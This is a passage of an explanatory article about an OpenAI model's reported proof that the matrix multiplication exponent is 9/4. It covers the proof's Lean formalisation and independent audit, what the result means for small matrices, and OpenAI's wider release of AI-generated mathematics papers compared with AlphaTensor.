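Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam also proved that OpenAI's method for the upper bound cannot go below 9/4. Like the 2.3078 limit for the laser method, this applied to only one kind of argument, and a different idea could have produced a lower bound on the exponent's value from above. Lower bounds for all algorithms had barely improved in decades. The best ones, such as Bläser's 2.5n², showed only that a constant multiple of n² products is necessary, so they left the lower bound on the exponent at 2.

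OpenAI's 111-page preprint of 24 November closed the gap by an indirect route. It connects matrix multiplication to a problem that seems to have nothing to do with it: testing whether all the items in a list are different. As Maier outlines it, the proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some algorithm multiplies matrices with an exponent below 9/4.
2. Take a network that tests whether the words in a list are all different. The network consists of small tensors joined together, each of which handles at most three bits. A sorting network provides one to start with, since sorting a list puts equal words next to each other.
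3. Use the supposed algorithm to compress this network into a cheaper one that does the same job. Then compress it again, and keep going.
4. A separate theorem puts a floor under the cost. Per bit of input, such networks always cost at least a fixed power of the word length, even if they test many lists at once and share work between them.
5. Enough rounds of compression would push the cost below the floor. That is impossible, so the algorithm cannot exist.

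Most of the 111 pages are about the third step, which assigns each tensor a "price" that behaves like a distance between the locations of its indices. The three indices of matrix multiplication form a triangle, and the critical case is a tripod with three equal arms, which gives the ratio 9/4.

The fourth step is also important in its own right, because it implies that ordinary circuits of "and", "or" and similar gates need more than a constant number of gates per bit to test whether a list has duplicates. For a list with n bits in total, they need at least about n · (log n)^η gates, where η is some positive number that the proof does not determine. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that earlier bounds for problems of this kind had all been proportional to n, and that two outside researchers spotted the result after nobody at OpenAI had noticed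 it. The second claim may be exaggerated, because Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) locates the step from networks to ordinary circuits in a proposition of the preprint itself.

### A certificate for every algorithm at once

Each scheme AlphaTensor finds can be proved correct by checking a finite list of Brent equations. The claim that ω is 9/4 can't be checked this way, because its lower bound covers infinitely many algorithms, for matrices of every size. It needs a proof, and 111 pages of new mathematics could easily contain mistakes.

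OpenAI therefore also wrote the proof in Lean, where a theorem and its proof are both pieces of code. A small program called the *kernel* accepts the theorem only if every step of the proof follows from the rules of logic and a few axioms. As with AlphaTensor's schemes, people can check the result without having to trust the system that found it.

Someone still has to read the theorem, because a correct proof of the wrong statement would be useless. Maier read the statement, which is in a short, readable file. It defines a program as a fixed sequence of steps, each of which may add, subtract or multiply constants, inputs and earlier results. Every operation counts equally, including additions. The outputs must equal the entries of the matrix product as exact formulas. The exponent is the lowest growth rate that such programs can approach, and the theorem states that it equals 9/4 over every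 field.

This covers all schemes and every way of applying them recursively. It does not cover programs that branch or that work with the individual digits of numbers. The formal version also omits division, although the preprint allows it. This omission matters little, since Strassen showed in 1973 that one can remove divisions over infinite fields without changing the exponent.

Go Check Yourself, a site that audits computer-checked proofs, rebuilt the formal proof from OpenAI's files and ran it through two separately written kernels, one in C++ and one in Rust. Both accepted it. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, has no gaps, and does not rely on OpenAI's other papers. It has 257,771 lines, not counting Lean's standard mathematical library. Rudich and Rousseau's proof, which covers only 3×3 matrices, is about four times as long.

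### What it means for small matrices

None of this helps with multiplying 4×4 or 5×5 matrices. The upper bound relies on a construction that is far too large to write out and gives no better scheme for any format AlphaTensor tried.

The lower bound is just as remote. For every n of at least 2, the preprint proves that multiplying n×n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, rounded up. (The Lean proof does not include this formula.) For small matrices, the result is weaker than the simplest bound of all, which is that a scheme with n² independent outputs needs at least n² products:

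| Format | n^(9/4)/2, rounded up | n² | Fewest products known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2×2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 3×3×3 | 6 | 9 | 23 |
| 4×4×4 | 12 | 16 | 48 (47 modulo 2) |
| 5×5×5 | 19 | 25 | 93 |

The formula exceeds n² only when n is above 16, and Bläser's 2.5n² only when n is above about 625. It therefore leaves open the minimum for 3×3 matrices with fractions and whether 47 products are enough for 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers. A theorem about the exponent describes how the number of products needed grows for very large matrices, and barely constrains that number at any particular size.

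The result does not speed up any computer either, but it gives a definite value to the many theoretical running times that contain ω, such as those of graph algorithms.

### About 4,000 questions

The matrix multiplication papers are a small part of what OpenAI released. In October the collection contained 722 papers, which OpenAI sorted into 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. On 25 November, 凤凰网's *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？*, a Chinese news report, counted 730 papers in 375 families. About 42% of the main results had a formal proof.

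*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, lists 40 families in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard even to solve approximately; a way to multiply n-digit whole numbers in fewer than n log n steps; and a proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours.

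Another result concerns the discrete Fourier transform, which AlphaTensor had rediscovered for short lists. The usual fast algorithm takes on the order of N log N operations for a list of length N. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes a paper from the November release showing that the minimum number of operations in the standard theoretical model is close to N times the square root of log N. As with ω, the paper gives both a better method and a matching lower bound.

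OpenAI estimates that each result took an average of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its slowest and most thorough consumer service. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The three hours are not directly comparable with AlphaTensor's week on a large cluster, because that week includes all of AlphaTensor's training, while OpenAI's figure excludes the training of the general model. The figure is also an average over the results that OpenAI selected, so it leaves out failed attempts, and the proof that ω = 9/4 may well have taken much longer.

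### General and single-problem systems

AlphaTensor could not have produced either half of the theorem, because TensorGame covers one fixed matrix format at a time and cannot prove that an algorithm does not exist. The OpenAI model needed no new game, network or reward for matrix multiplication, and it also handled hundreds of other problems. This is strong evidence that a general system can do important mathematics for which nobody had found a suitable game.

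The proof about ω is much weaker evidence that general systems have made specialised ones unnecessary. The record algorithms for 5×5, 6×6 and 7×7 matrices still come from random walks on flip graphs, and the proof does not test whether the OpenAI model could beat them. The model's successes also don't show how reliable it is. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 research questions, and it produced fewer than ten families of results per hundred questions. This is not an exact success rate, because one family can answer several questions, but most of the questions evidently did not lead to a published result.

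A general-purpose model's answers are also harder to trust without extra checking. Unlike TensorGame, a paper in ordinary mathematical prose has no built-in test of correctness. In late November, more than half of the main results in OpenAI's collection had no formal proof. OpenAI calls the collection "raw research data" and warns that such results may contain errors. In October it withdrew three algebraic geometry papers that had no formal proofs after someone found a wrong sign.

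Lean can check proofs of almost any mathematical statement, whereas the Brent equations can check only matrix multiplication schemes. But someone first has to translate the statement and its whole proof into Lean, and a new scheme needs no such translation.

The model's proofs show why their results hold, which AlphaTensor's lists of weights do not. Li could identify the key lemma and apply it to Strassen's old tensor, and Pass could turn an existence proof into an explicit algorithm within a month. Researchers had learned something comparable from AlphaTensor mainly for skew-symmetric matrices. The mathematicians who advise OpenAI told Constantin (*OpenAI maths release*, 2026) that publication is "the beginning, not the completion" of the work.

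Outsiders can check the theorem, but it is less clear how the model found its proofs. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results in October and has not released the model, so outsiders cannot repeat the discovery.
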